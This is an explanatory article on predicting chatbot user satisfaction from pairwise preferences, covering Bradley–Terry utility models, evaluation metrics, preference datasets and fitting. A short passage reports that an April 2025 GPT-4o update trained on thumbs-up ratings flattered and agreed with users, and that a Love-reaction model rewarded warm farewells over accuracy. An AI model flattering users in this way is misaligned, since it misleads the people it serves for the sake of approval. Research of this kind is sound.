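# Predicting user satisfaction with chatbot responses from pairwise preferences and user context

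## What a satisfaction estimator predicts

A satisfaction estimator is a statistical model that scores a chatbot's responses by predicting how much a given user will value them. Developers usually fit it to records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person chose. The fitted model can then rank responses that nobody has judged, compare chatbots, or help train a new one.

Suppose a user asks how to claim a refund for a cancelled train. Answer A is three sentences long and gives the deadline. Answer B runs to a page and includes a table of ticket types. The user picks A. This record is a *pairwise preference*, and it shows only that this person valued A above B for this request at this moment. It does not show how much better the user thought A was, or why. The answers differ in length, layout and perhaps accuracy, and a single choice cannot separate the three. The user may also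 have found both answers useless and picked the shorter one.

An estimator combines many such records by giving each response a *utility*, a number that stands for how much a user values it. Analysts can't observe utility directly, so they infer the relative utility of two responses from which one a user chooses. *Satisfaction* is how content a user is with one response or conversation, judged without comparing it to an alternative. Users report it by answering a survey question or clicking a thumbs-up button.

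The estimator takes two kinds of input. A *response feature* is a measured property of an answer, such as its length, number of tables or judged accuracy. A *context feature* describes the user, the task or the conversation, such as whether the user is on a phone, whether the request concerns code, or how many messages came before. Both answers in a pair share a context, so a context feature cancels when the model subtracts one utility from the other, unless it changes the weight on some response feature. For example, being on a phone cannot by itself favour A or B, but it can increase the weight on brevity.

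### Better than the other answer, or good enough

The gap between relative utility and satisfaction matters in best-of-N sampling, which many systems use to generate several candidate answers and show the user only the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that an estimator trained on pairwise choices can rank the candidates, but its scores don't show whether any of them is acceptable, so the system may deliver the best of several bad answers. In their experiments, the number of selected answers that fell below a minimum standard more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A larger pool offers more choice but also contains more bad answers that an imperfect estimator can overrate.

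Rho and Lee propose letting judges reject all the answers, which gives the scores a reference point. In the train example, a third button marked "neither" would have distinguished a user who liked A from one who disliked both answers but disliked B more. Most preference datasets lack this option, or analysts discard the data it produces. Rho and Lee cite HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset whose makers collected a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, then removed those pairs before training.

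### From utilities to choice probabilities

The usual bridge between utilities and choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Writing U(A) and U(B) for the two utilities, it assumes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(B) − U(A)))

Utility is measured in *logits*. If responses A and B have equal utility, the model predicts that the user will pick A 50% of the time. This rises to 60% if A leads by 0.39 logits and to 88% if A leads by 2 logits.

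*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form, in which each item has a positive strength and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Setting each strength to the exponential of a utility gives the formula above. Rho and Lee use another derivation, which explains why the same person might choose differently on another day. They assume that a judge's valuation of an answer when choosing is its utility plus a random error, and that the judge picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities for two answers take the Bradley–Terry form. This randomness limits how accurate any estimator can be. If every pair had a true gap of 0.39 logits, even an estimator that knew the utilities perfectly would predict only 60% of the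 choices correctly.

The formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so scores of 1 and 3 predict the same choice as 101 and 103. The scale has no natural zero, and a score of 3 does not mean the user is content. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had data that left the position of the scores undetermined, and they shifted and rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them.

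Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the formula to allow for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Under Bradley–Terry alone, a wide enough gap makes the better option almost certain to win, but people misread things and press the wrong button however wide the gap is. With the adjustment, a lead of 2 logits gives the better option a predicted 84% chance of winning instead of 88%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%.

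### Measures of a good prediction

An analyst tests an estimator on *held-out data*, meaning choices or ratings kept out of the fitting. Four measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | The share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score; guessing gives 50% | The preferred response scores higher in 640 of 1,000 pairs, so accuracy is 64% |
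| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one; guessing gives 0.5 | Four liked and five disliked answers make 20 pairings; the liked answer scores higher in 15, so AUC is 0.75 |
| Log loss | The negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over cases; lower is better | Giving 60% to the answer the user picks costs 0.51; giving it 1% costs 4.61 |
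| Calibration | How closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies | Among 100 pairs where the model gives the first answer a 70% chance, users pick it about 70 times |

Pairwise accuracy and AUC measure *discrimination*, the ability to score better responses above worse ones, regardless of how far apart the scores are. Doubling every utility leaves both metrics unchanged but changes the predicted probabilities. A gap of 0.39 logits becomes 0.78, which raises the predicted probability that a user chooses the first answer from 60% to 69%. If users choose it 60% of the time, the doubled model is overconfident, and its log loss and calibration are worse. A model that always predicts 50% has a log loss of 0.69, and a confident but badly scaled estimator can have a higher log loss than that while still ranking most pairs correctly.

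Pairwise accuracy compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas AUC computed on individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also compares answers to different prompts, such as one about train refunds and one about calculus. Training only on choices between answers to the same prompt doesn't require an estimator's scores to be comparable across prompts, so the estimator can have good pairwise accuracy but a poor AUC.

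Calibration can be good in practice, at least near the training data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic tested its preference models, which are language models fitted to crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot responses. The researchers grouped held-out pairs by the gap between the two scores and compared accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident, so people agreed with them somewhat more often than the scores implied. Calibration weakened at higher scores, which matters when a chatbot is trained to reach them.

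### Two lines of work

Attempts to predict satisfaction go back to telephone systems. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed a way to evaluate spoken dialogue systems such as train-timetable services. It modelled performance as a weighted measure of task success minus weighted penalties, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. Users rated their satisfaction in a survey, and linear regression found the weights that best reproduced those ratings. Developers could then predict satisfaction from these measures without further surveys. In a worked example with sixteen invented users, task success had a coefficient of 0.40 and repairs had a coefficient of −0.78, and together they accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Because the users were invented, the 92% is not evidence about real people.

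Walker and colleagues rightly warned against applying a fitted formula to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted the weights on one real system and tested them on another, the results depended heavily on which system they tested. The framework also failed to distinguish between groups of users, a distinction that an estimator with user context is meant to make. Later researchers predicted satisfaction after each exchange instead of once per dialogue, and many replaced the hand-chosen measures with numerical representations of the text.

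Later work still aims to predict an absolute level of satisfaction. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect self-reported dissatisfaction from what users wrote. In their English data, 17.8% of the labels marked dissatisfaction, so random guessing would score 17.8% on their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve. Their models beat that by up to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the text carries a weak but real signal. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studies the AI-written summaries above search results and predicts a satisfaction level from what the user does on the page and the context in which they do it. Both kinds of evidence are available only after the user has seen the response, so they can help a developer audit a system but can't be used to choose between two drafts before either is shown.

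The other line of research began with robots and video games. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train software on tasks for which nobody could specify a suitable reward, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to learn a reward function from the answers by minimising log loss under the Bradley–Terry model, and trained a second network to act to earn that reward. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair, and the software needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment.

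Chatbot developers used the same method with text instead of clips. In Anthropic's version, crowdworkers held conversations with a model and picked the more helpful of two responses at every turn. The resulting estimator, called a *reward model*, is a language model that outputs a score for a response. Paid annotators often make the choices, and their tastes may differ from those of the user the chatbot later serves.

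Reward models and satisfaction estimates can disagree. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of whole conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Their method had GPT-4 write a rubric from labelled conversations and then apply it to new ones. It reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 75.4 out of 100. An off-the-shelf reward model reached 52.7. Lin and colleagues attribute the reward model's lower score to its training data, which did not come from the users in these conversations. The reward model's lack of a zero point is another likely cause, since a thumbs-up is an absolute judgment and the model had learned only relative ones. The result shows that a reward model cannot be assumed to predict satisfaction,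 but Lin and colleagues tested only one small public model, so it does not show how well a better one would do.

### Who uses these estimators

Public chatbot leaderboards use the same mathematics as the kind of estimator described above, but they score each model rather than each response. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes how they collect votes between two models' answers to the same prompt and fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model.

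Companies also use estimators to judge a new model before release. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They averaged its scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of Love reactions that Meta then saw in live tests. This is strong evidence that the model can predict averages over many users, but much weaker evidence that it can predict any one person's reaction, particularly as only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues themselves call the reaction a proxy for satisfaction.

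A model router sends each prompt to the chatbot likely to answer it best. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for every available chatbot. Their router took first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in January 2025, 25 points above the previous leader. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a commercial successor, released in February 2026 and built on more than five million votes. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI also trained GPT-5's router on how often users preferred a response, along with when they switched models and measured correctness.

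Laboratories also train chatbots directly on users' feedback. Han and colleagues added their Love score to the rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave the Love score the most weight received 28% more Love reactions, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version trained without it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly with a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model was flattering and agreeing with users noticeably more than before.

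## Choosing the feedback to learn from

An estimator can learn a taste only if people with that taste judged answers that differed in the relevant way. Developers collect such judgments from volunteers on public sites, from paid panels, and from the logs of deployed chatbots. Arena is the main public site. Datasets from paid panels include PRISM, introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), and Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

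| Source | What it records | Judgments per person | Who takes part | What is known about them | Models judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | One of two answers, a tie, or "both bad" | About 4 votes per network address | Volunteers | Very little | Those on the site in 2023–2025 |
| PRISM | A 1–100 rating of each answer | Median of 19 turns in 6 conversations | 1,500 paid participants | A detailed survey | 21 models from 2023 |
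| Community Alignment | The best of four answers | Median of 67 turns in 26 conversations | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Demographics and some reasons for choices | One model's varied answers and a default Llama answer |
| Buttons in a chatbot | A like, a dislike or nothing | Usually none | Users who choose to react | Whatever the operator stores | Current ones |
| Follow-up messages | Signs of approval or complaint | Depends on how long the user stays | Users who keep talking | Mainly what they write | Mostly 2023 models in public logs |

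The counts of judgments per person aren't all in the same unit. Picking the best of four answers gives three pairs, one for each answer it beat, so 67 picks give about 200 pairs. Rating all four answers gives six pairs if there are no ties. But pairs from the same screen share a prompt and answers, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

### Votes from the public

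On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes, and only then sees which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. The site also picks the models at random, so a voter's tastes don't affect which ones they see. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site drew more than 240,000 votes in its first months, and that these agreed well with expert judgments.

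*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) pools 128,317 English-language comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. Voters picked the left answer in 34% of comparisons and the right answer in 35%, declared a tie in 17% and rejected both answers in 15%. An analyst who keeps only the clear wins therefore discards almost a third of the votes, including the rejections of both answers, which are the only votes with direct information about whether an answer was good enough.

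People choose whether to visit Arena and then whether to vote. Fradkin and colleagues point out that a user may be more likely to vote when an answer suits their taste. Random pairing doesn't remove this bias, because it arises after the answers appear. If people who like tables vote whenever they see a good one and everyone else leaves without voting, the votes will overstate how popular tables are.

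Arena data also contain little about any one voter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote carries an identifier based on the voter's network address, so someone who votes at home and at work may count as two voters, and everyone in an office with one connection may count as one. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. Only 6% of identifiers were active for a month or more, with about 15 such votes each. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, the votes linked to one voter mostly come from a single sitting. These data can show that tastes vary from vote to vote, but they are poor evidence on whether someone who prefers short answers one week will still prefer them the next.

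*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 active Arena users. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings, a scoring method from chess. Because the result depends heavily on the method, the lower figure may largely result from fitting many scores to few votes, and it is weak evidence that users disagree that much.

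A vote of "both bad" also changes meaning over time. Chen and colleagues estimated that the share of such votes on the same unchanged pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among identifiers active for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also voted "both bad" more often from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. Changes in the prompts and the site's interface didn't explain the rise. Yet the stronger model's share of clear wins stayed flat in 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest that voters reject both answers when neither reaches a personal threshold, and that this threshold rose as better models appeared.

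Analysts can therefore combine clear wins from different months more safely than "both bad" votes. But much of the drift can be corrected. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly shift and subtracted it, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Paid panels

PRISM's organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, in late 2023. Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values, their use of chatbots and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant placed each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that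 earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn.

Ratings record how strongly a person prefers an answer. Scores of 90 and 30 give the same winner as scores of 62 and 60, but the first pair shows a much stronger preference. Kirk and colleagues accept two drawbacks to get this information. Rating takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise, and one person's 70 may be another person's 50. Analysts can avoid the second problem by turning each person's ratings into choices, but they then lose the information about preference strength.

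PRISM's design limits what an estimator can learn from it. The organisers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the data can't show whether a user wants a paragraph or a page. Two thirds of the conversations are about values or controversies, so the data are a poor guide to what people want from coding help. The participants all speak English, and they are disproportionately White, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and Arena, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, while some open models did better. They suggest that the topics, the people or their incentives may account for this.

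Zhang and colleagues collected many more choices from each person. Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India earned between $28 and $90 an hour and explained 44% of their choices. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which is valuable for an estimator that uses context. If one person prefers a short answer about grief and another prefers a long one about tax, those two choices alone don't show whether the people differ or the tasks do. Having both people judge the same answers makes it possible to tell.

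The set of answers offered can also hide a preference. If a bereaved user wants religious comfort and sees four secular answers, they will pick one, and that pick will look like a preference for secular comfort. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people to choose among answers that reflected different values, and compared their choices with what 21 language models wrote. The models' answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers contained one that reflected traditional values.

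For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked a model to write several answers representing diverse values. In tests, this raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. When they fine-tuned models to favour particular values, ordinary sets of answers produced win rates close to chance, while the more varied sets produced win rates of around 70–90%. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers and judged the results in these fine-tuning experiments. These experiments show that variety makes a preference easier to learn, but people choose less consistently than a single judge, so the gain with real annotators could be smaller.

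### Likes, dislikes and regenerated answers

A company that runs a chatbot can learn from its own users' reactions to its current models, but few users react. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3% and says those people often hold extreme opinions. Likes are also much more common than dislikes. *MemoryBench* (2025), a test of how chatbots learn from feedback, used earlier findings to set how often its simulated users react. They reacted to 6.5% of answers, with 86% likes and 14% dislikes. An analyst who counts every unrated answer as a failure will mostly train the estimator to predict which users rate answers.

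*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving engaging chatbots in production, describes several ways in which likes mislead:

- Users often ignored a useful clarifying question and liked the concrete answer that followed it. Models trained on likes therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
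- The ratio of likes to dislikes differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. An estimator could score well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.

Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Love reactions on Meta AI. Their estimator gave high scores to warm, emotional farewells and was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Likes can still help compare whole versions of a chatbot, because some of these biases affect every version in the same way. In *CharacterFlywheel*, predicted thumbs-up rates and a reward model trained on preferences gave similar win rates between versions.

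When a user regenerates an answer, they see two answers to the same prompt, which makes this feedback more like pairwise preferences. Clicking "regenerate" shows only that the user wanted another answer, perhaps out of curiosity, and not what they thought of the new one. If the user then keeps one of the two, the log contains a comparison, but the answer they rejected or doubted always came first.

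### What users write next

Unhappy users can also complain or ask again. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to look for such reactions in 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. They gave it nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. GPT-4 found at least one sign in about 12.8% of the conversations. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa), was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Human annotators agreed with each other to a similar degree.

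Wang and colleagues report dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5% of 88,920 unique conversations from the same source. With buttons, likes outnumber dislikes by about six to one. Written feedback may be more negative because a complaint can get the user a better answer, which a dislike usually can't. Neither ratio measures how satisfied users are overall.

A complaint also identifies a bad answer without supplying a better one. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want and write an improved answer, which they paired with the original and treated as preferred. The user never saw the improved answer, so these pairs are partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues looked for conversations in which the user complained about an answer and was then satisfied with the revision, but found only 491. To get more pairs, they matched each answer that drew a complaint with a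 new answer from the model they were training. After two rounds of training on these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of demanding requests from real users, rose from 48.7 to 51.7.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got more mixed results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from Arena's website. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, very little of it positive. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained some. Narrower categories may be easier to detect. The classifier in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) was correct for 89% of the messages it labelled as checking an answer and 92% of those it labelled as challenging one.

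Praise caused a different problem. In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users were encouraging the model to comply. An estimator trained to value praise would learn to score the answers to those prompts highly.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints, either using the complaint or from the prompt alone. They fine-tuned two small models on each kind of answer, using each of the two collections of chats, which made four comparisons. Including the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, in three of the four. It worsened results on WildBench in all four, and in one case the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that WildBench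 requests are already clear, and training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following instructions closely.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation. In their 1,000 examples from real conversations, showing a model the user's feedback raised the share of problems it fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. When only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Liu and colleagues also used a language model as the judge, so they may have missed some real improvements. However, the automatic check of whether an answer fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human reviewers in real conversations (kappa of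 0.24), which weakens the rebuttal.

Both papers test how to improve a chatbot, so their results are only indirect evidence about predicting satisfaction. More relevantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues judged only 47.9% of the feedback to apply to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest was personal, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The researchers discarded this feedback because they wanted answers that were better for everybody. A developer who wants to predict one user's satisfaction should keep such feedback and link it to that user.

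### How far the measures agree

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025 and had each talk to four chatbots side by side. Participants ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10. The study also recorded which chatbot each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each.

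The top chatbot by ratings was also the top by willingness to pay 72.3% of the time, the highest agreement between any two measures. Even when the same person rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time. Explicit judgments and behaviour agreed only about 30–39% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four chatbots.

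The payment was hypothetical, and participants named a price soon after giving ratings, so some of the 72.3% may come from people repeating themselves. Kirk and colleagues told participants to talk to every chatbot for long enough to form an opinion, so behaviour may be more informative in everyday use. Even then, a user may write more because they enjoy a conversation or because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, and a message count doesn't show which.

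Panel participants change over time, and so do the models. Among the returning participants, the share who used chatbots every day rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%. PRISM's ratings therefore come largely from people with much less experience than today's users. The models in the Arena data that Fradkin and colleagues used are also out of date. By November 2026, the benchmark index the study relied on had stopped scoring them.

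### Matching the label to the question

The differences between these sources suggest a procedure for choosing among them.

1. **Write down the prediction.** Name the user, the answers and the moment. "Which of these two drafts will this returning customer choose?" needs different data from "What share of new users will be content with this answer?"
2. **Choose a relative or an absolute label.** Use side-by-side choices to rank drafts. To predict contentment, use ratings, "both bad" votes or satisfaction reports. Record when people gave them, and have people keep judging a fixed set of old answers so that changes in standards are visible.
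3. **Count judgments per person.** Arena's volume suits an estimate for the average voter. An estimate for one person needs many judgments from that person, preferably on different days. Community Alignment has more per person than PRISM, and a chatbot's own logs may have more still.
4. **Check that the answers differ enough.** If the estimator must learn whether users want long answers, PRISM's 50-word limit rules it out. If it must learn about values, ordinary samples from one model may contain too little variety.
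5. **Compare the raters with the intended users.** Look at language, task and experience with chatbots. In production logs, ask a random sample of users who gave no feedback what they thought, since they may differ from those who did.
6. **Test the cheap label against the one that matters.** Ask a few hundred current users directly, then check how often likes, follow-up messages or message counts lead to the same conclusion. If they agree as rarely as behaviour and explicit judgments did in PRISM-X, don't use them as a substitute.

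## Fitting a utility function to pairwise choices

To fit an estimator, an analyst writes utility as a formula with unknown weights, then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The training loss

Let d be the utility of the chosen answer minus the utility of the rejected one. The model gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and averaging over n pairs gives the quantity to minimise:

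Loss = (1/n) × Σ ln(1 + exp(−d))

This is log loss applied to pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 logits, 0.69 if the two scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer trails by 2. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes how reward models use the same loss, but they compute the scores with a language model instead of the formula.

In the simplest formula, utility is b·x, the sum of the response features x, each multiplied by its weight in b. Then d depends only on the differences between the two answers' features, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on those differences, without an intercept. Each pair pushes the weights towards the features of the chosen answer, with a force equal to one minus the probability that the model gave that choice. The force is 0.1 for a choice given a probability of 90%, and 0.9 for one given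 10%. The fit is complete when the pushes from all the pairs add up to zero.

### An example with two features

Suppose an analyst has 300 choices between pairs of answers that differ in length, in whether they contain a table, or both. When the lengths differ, one answer is one standard deviation longer than the other.

| Type of pair | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length only: one answer is longer, and neither has a table | 100 | 60 users pick the longer answer |
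| Length plus table: the longer answer also has a table | 100 | 70 pick the longer answer with the table |
| Trade-off: one answer is longer, and the other has a table | 100 | 58 pick the answer with the table |

The length-only pairs suggest a weight on length of ln(60/40) = 0.405 logits. The length-plus-table pairs suggest that the two weights add up to ln(70/30) = 0.847, which leaves 0.442 for the table. These weights give the two answers in a trade-off pair almost equal utility, so the model predicts that 51 of 100 users will pick the table, but 58 did. Two weights can't match all three results exactly, so the analyst raises the table weight to 0.59 and lowers the length weight to 0.31, where changing either one no longer reduces the loss. The predictions are then 58, 71 and 57, and the loss is 0.655, compared with 0.658 for the first attempt and 0.693 for guessing.

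With only the length-plus-table pairs, the analyst could have learned the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits personal weights to pairwise choices, gives the general condition for separating them: the differences between answers must cover every direction in the space of features. Real chatbot answers often meet this condition only partly, because long answers also tend to have more headings and bold text. Fitting can also fail if every user picks the longer answer, because the loss keeps falling as the weight on length grows. Analysts usually add a penalty for large weights to prevent this.

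### Measured features and embeddings

The list x can hold hand-picked properties of an answer. *RSI Arena* (2026), which rates models from people's votes, uses length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and counts of headings, list items and bold passages. It enters each property as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum, so 200 tokens against 100 counts the same as 2,000 against 1,000. This formula suits a leaderboard, but it doesn't give a single answer its own utility, because the differences don't add up. With answers of 100, 200 and 400 tokens, comparing the first with the second gives 1/3, as does comparing the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third gives 3/5 instead of 2/3. To score answers individually, an analyst can use the logarithm of length, because differences in log length do add up.

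Anyone can read the weights on measured features, notice an implausible one, or set the weight on length to zero. But the weights on measured features can also include the effects of features nobody measured. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) warns that the weight on length probably reflects completeness as well as wordiness, since a thorough answer needs more words. A positive weight on length therefore doesn't show that padding an answer would please users.

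The alternative is an *embedding*, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that a language model computes from a text. An embedding can carry information about tone, relevance or a misread question, but its individual numbers have no agreed meaning. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) fits reward models to embeddings in more than 12,000 experimental setups and proves how quickly such models approach the true utilities as data accumulate. It also points out that a model used only for ranking just needs to get the order right, so it can be trained as an ordinary classifier instead of with the Bradley–Terry loss. This loses the logit scale, which an analyst needs to predict how often users will choose each answer.

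Caoui left out embeddings of the answers for a different reason. Standard embeddings mainly record what a text is about, so a concise explanation of quantum computing and a rambling one can have nearly identical embeddings. This is a good argument against feeding standard embeddings into a small formula, but a weaker one against reward models whose training also adjusts the language model itself, since they can learn to magnify whichever small differences predict choices.

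As a compromise, *sparse autoencoders* rewrite a language model's internal numbers as a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* traces each score to a few of these features. *SparseRM* (2025) trains a small scoring layer on the features most relevant to preferences. It matched or beat mainstream reward models while training less than 1% as many parameters. Somebody still has to inspect examples to decide what each feature represents.

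### Why a shared context cancels

A context feature can affect a ranking only by changing the weight on some response feature. To see why, let c be the list of context features, and write utility as

U = b·x + g·c + c′Bx

The weights in g raise or lower the utility of every answer in a given context. The last part contains the *interaction terms*: each multiplies one context feature by one response feature and by a weight from the grid B. Two answers to the same prompt have different features, x₁ and x₂, but the same context c. Subtracting one utility from the other gives

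U₁ − U₂ = b·(x₁ − x₂) + c′B(x₁ − x₂)

The term g·c appears in both utilities and vanishes, while the interaction terms remain.

The three example users each see a long answer and a short one. The hard-to-please user values every answer 2 logits less than the typical user does. The user who dislikes length has an interaction term that lowers the weight on length from 0.39 to −0.41. In the final column, users also have a "both bad" button with a utility of 0.

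| User | Utility of long answer | Utility of short answer | Chance of picking the long answer over the short one | Chance of "both bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.39 | 1.00 | 60% | 13% |
| Hard to please | −0.61 | −1.00 | 60% | 52% |
| Dislikes length | 0.59 | 1.00 | 40% | 18% |

Whether a user accepts either answer depends far more on how hard they are to please than on their dislike of length. But only the dislike of length helps rank the two answers, and it reverses their order.

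The same result holds for nonlinear formulas. A neural network could compute any function of a user's age, profession and past complaints, but if it adds the same amount to both answers' scores, that amount cancels, and training on pairs doesn't correct errors in it. To affect the predicted choice, profile information must change how the network weighs some property of the answers.

According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, general choice models handle the same problem by giving each alternative its own coefficient on a feature of the person, measured relative to a baseline alternative. This works when the alternatives have lasting identities, such as named chatbots, and it amounts to an interaction between the person and the chatbot's name. If the alternatives are only "left answer" and "right answer", the coefficients would only show that some people favour one side of the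 screen.

### A scale without a zero or a fixed unit

In the basic Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every utility changes no predicted choice, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. Because g·c vanishes, an analyst can also add a different constant for each prompt and user without changing any predicted choice. In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), users fall into groups with different tastes, and each group has its own unknown constant. The paper fixes these constants by making each group's utilities sum to zero. This convention gives all groups the same average utility, whether or not their users are equally satisfied.

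The same applies to tasks. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that utilities can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training pairs. If people compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, scores of 3 for a poem and 1 for a program wouldn't show that the poem's reader was happier.

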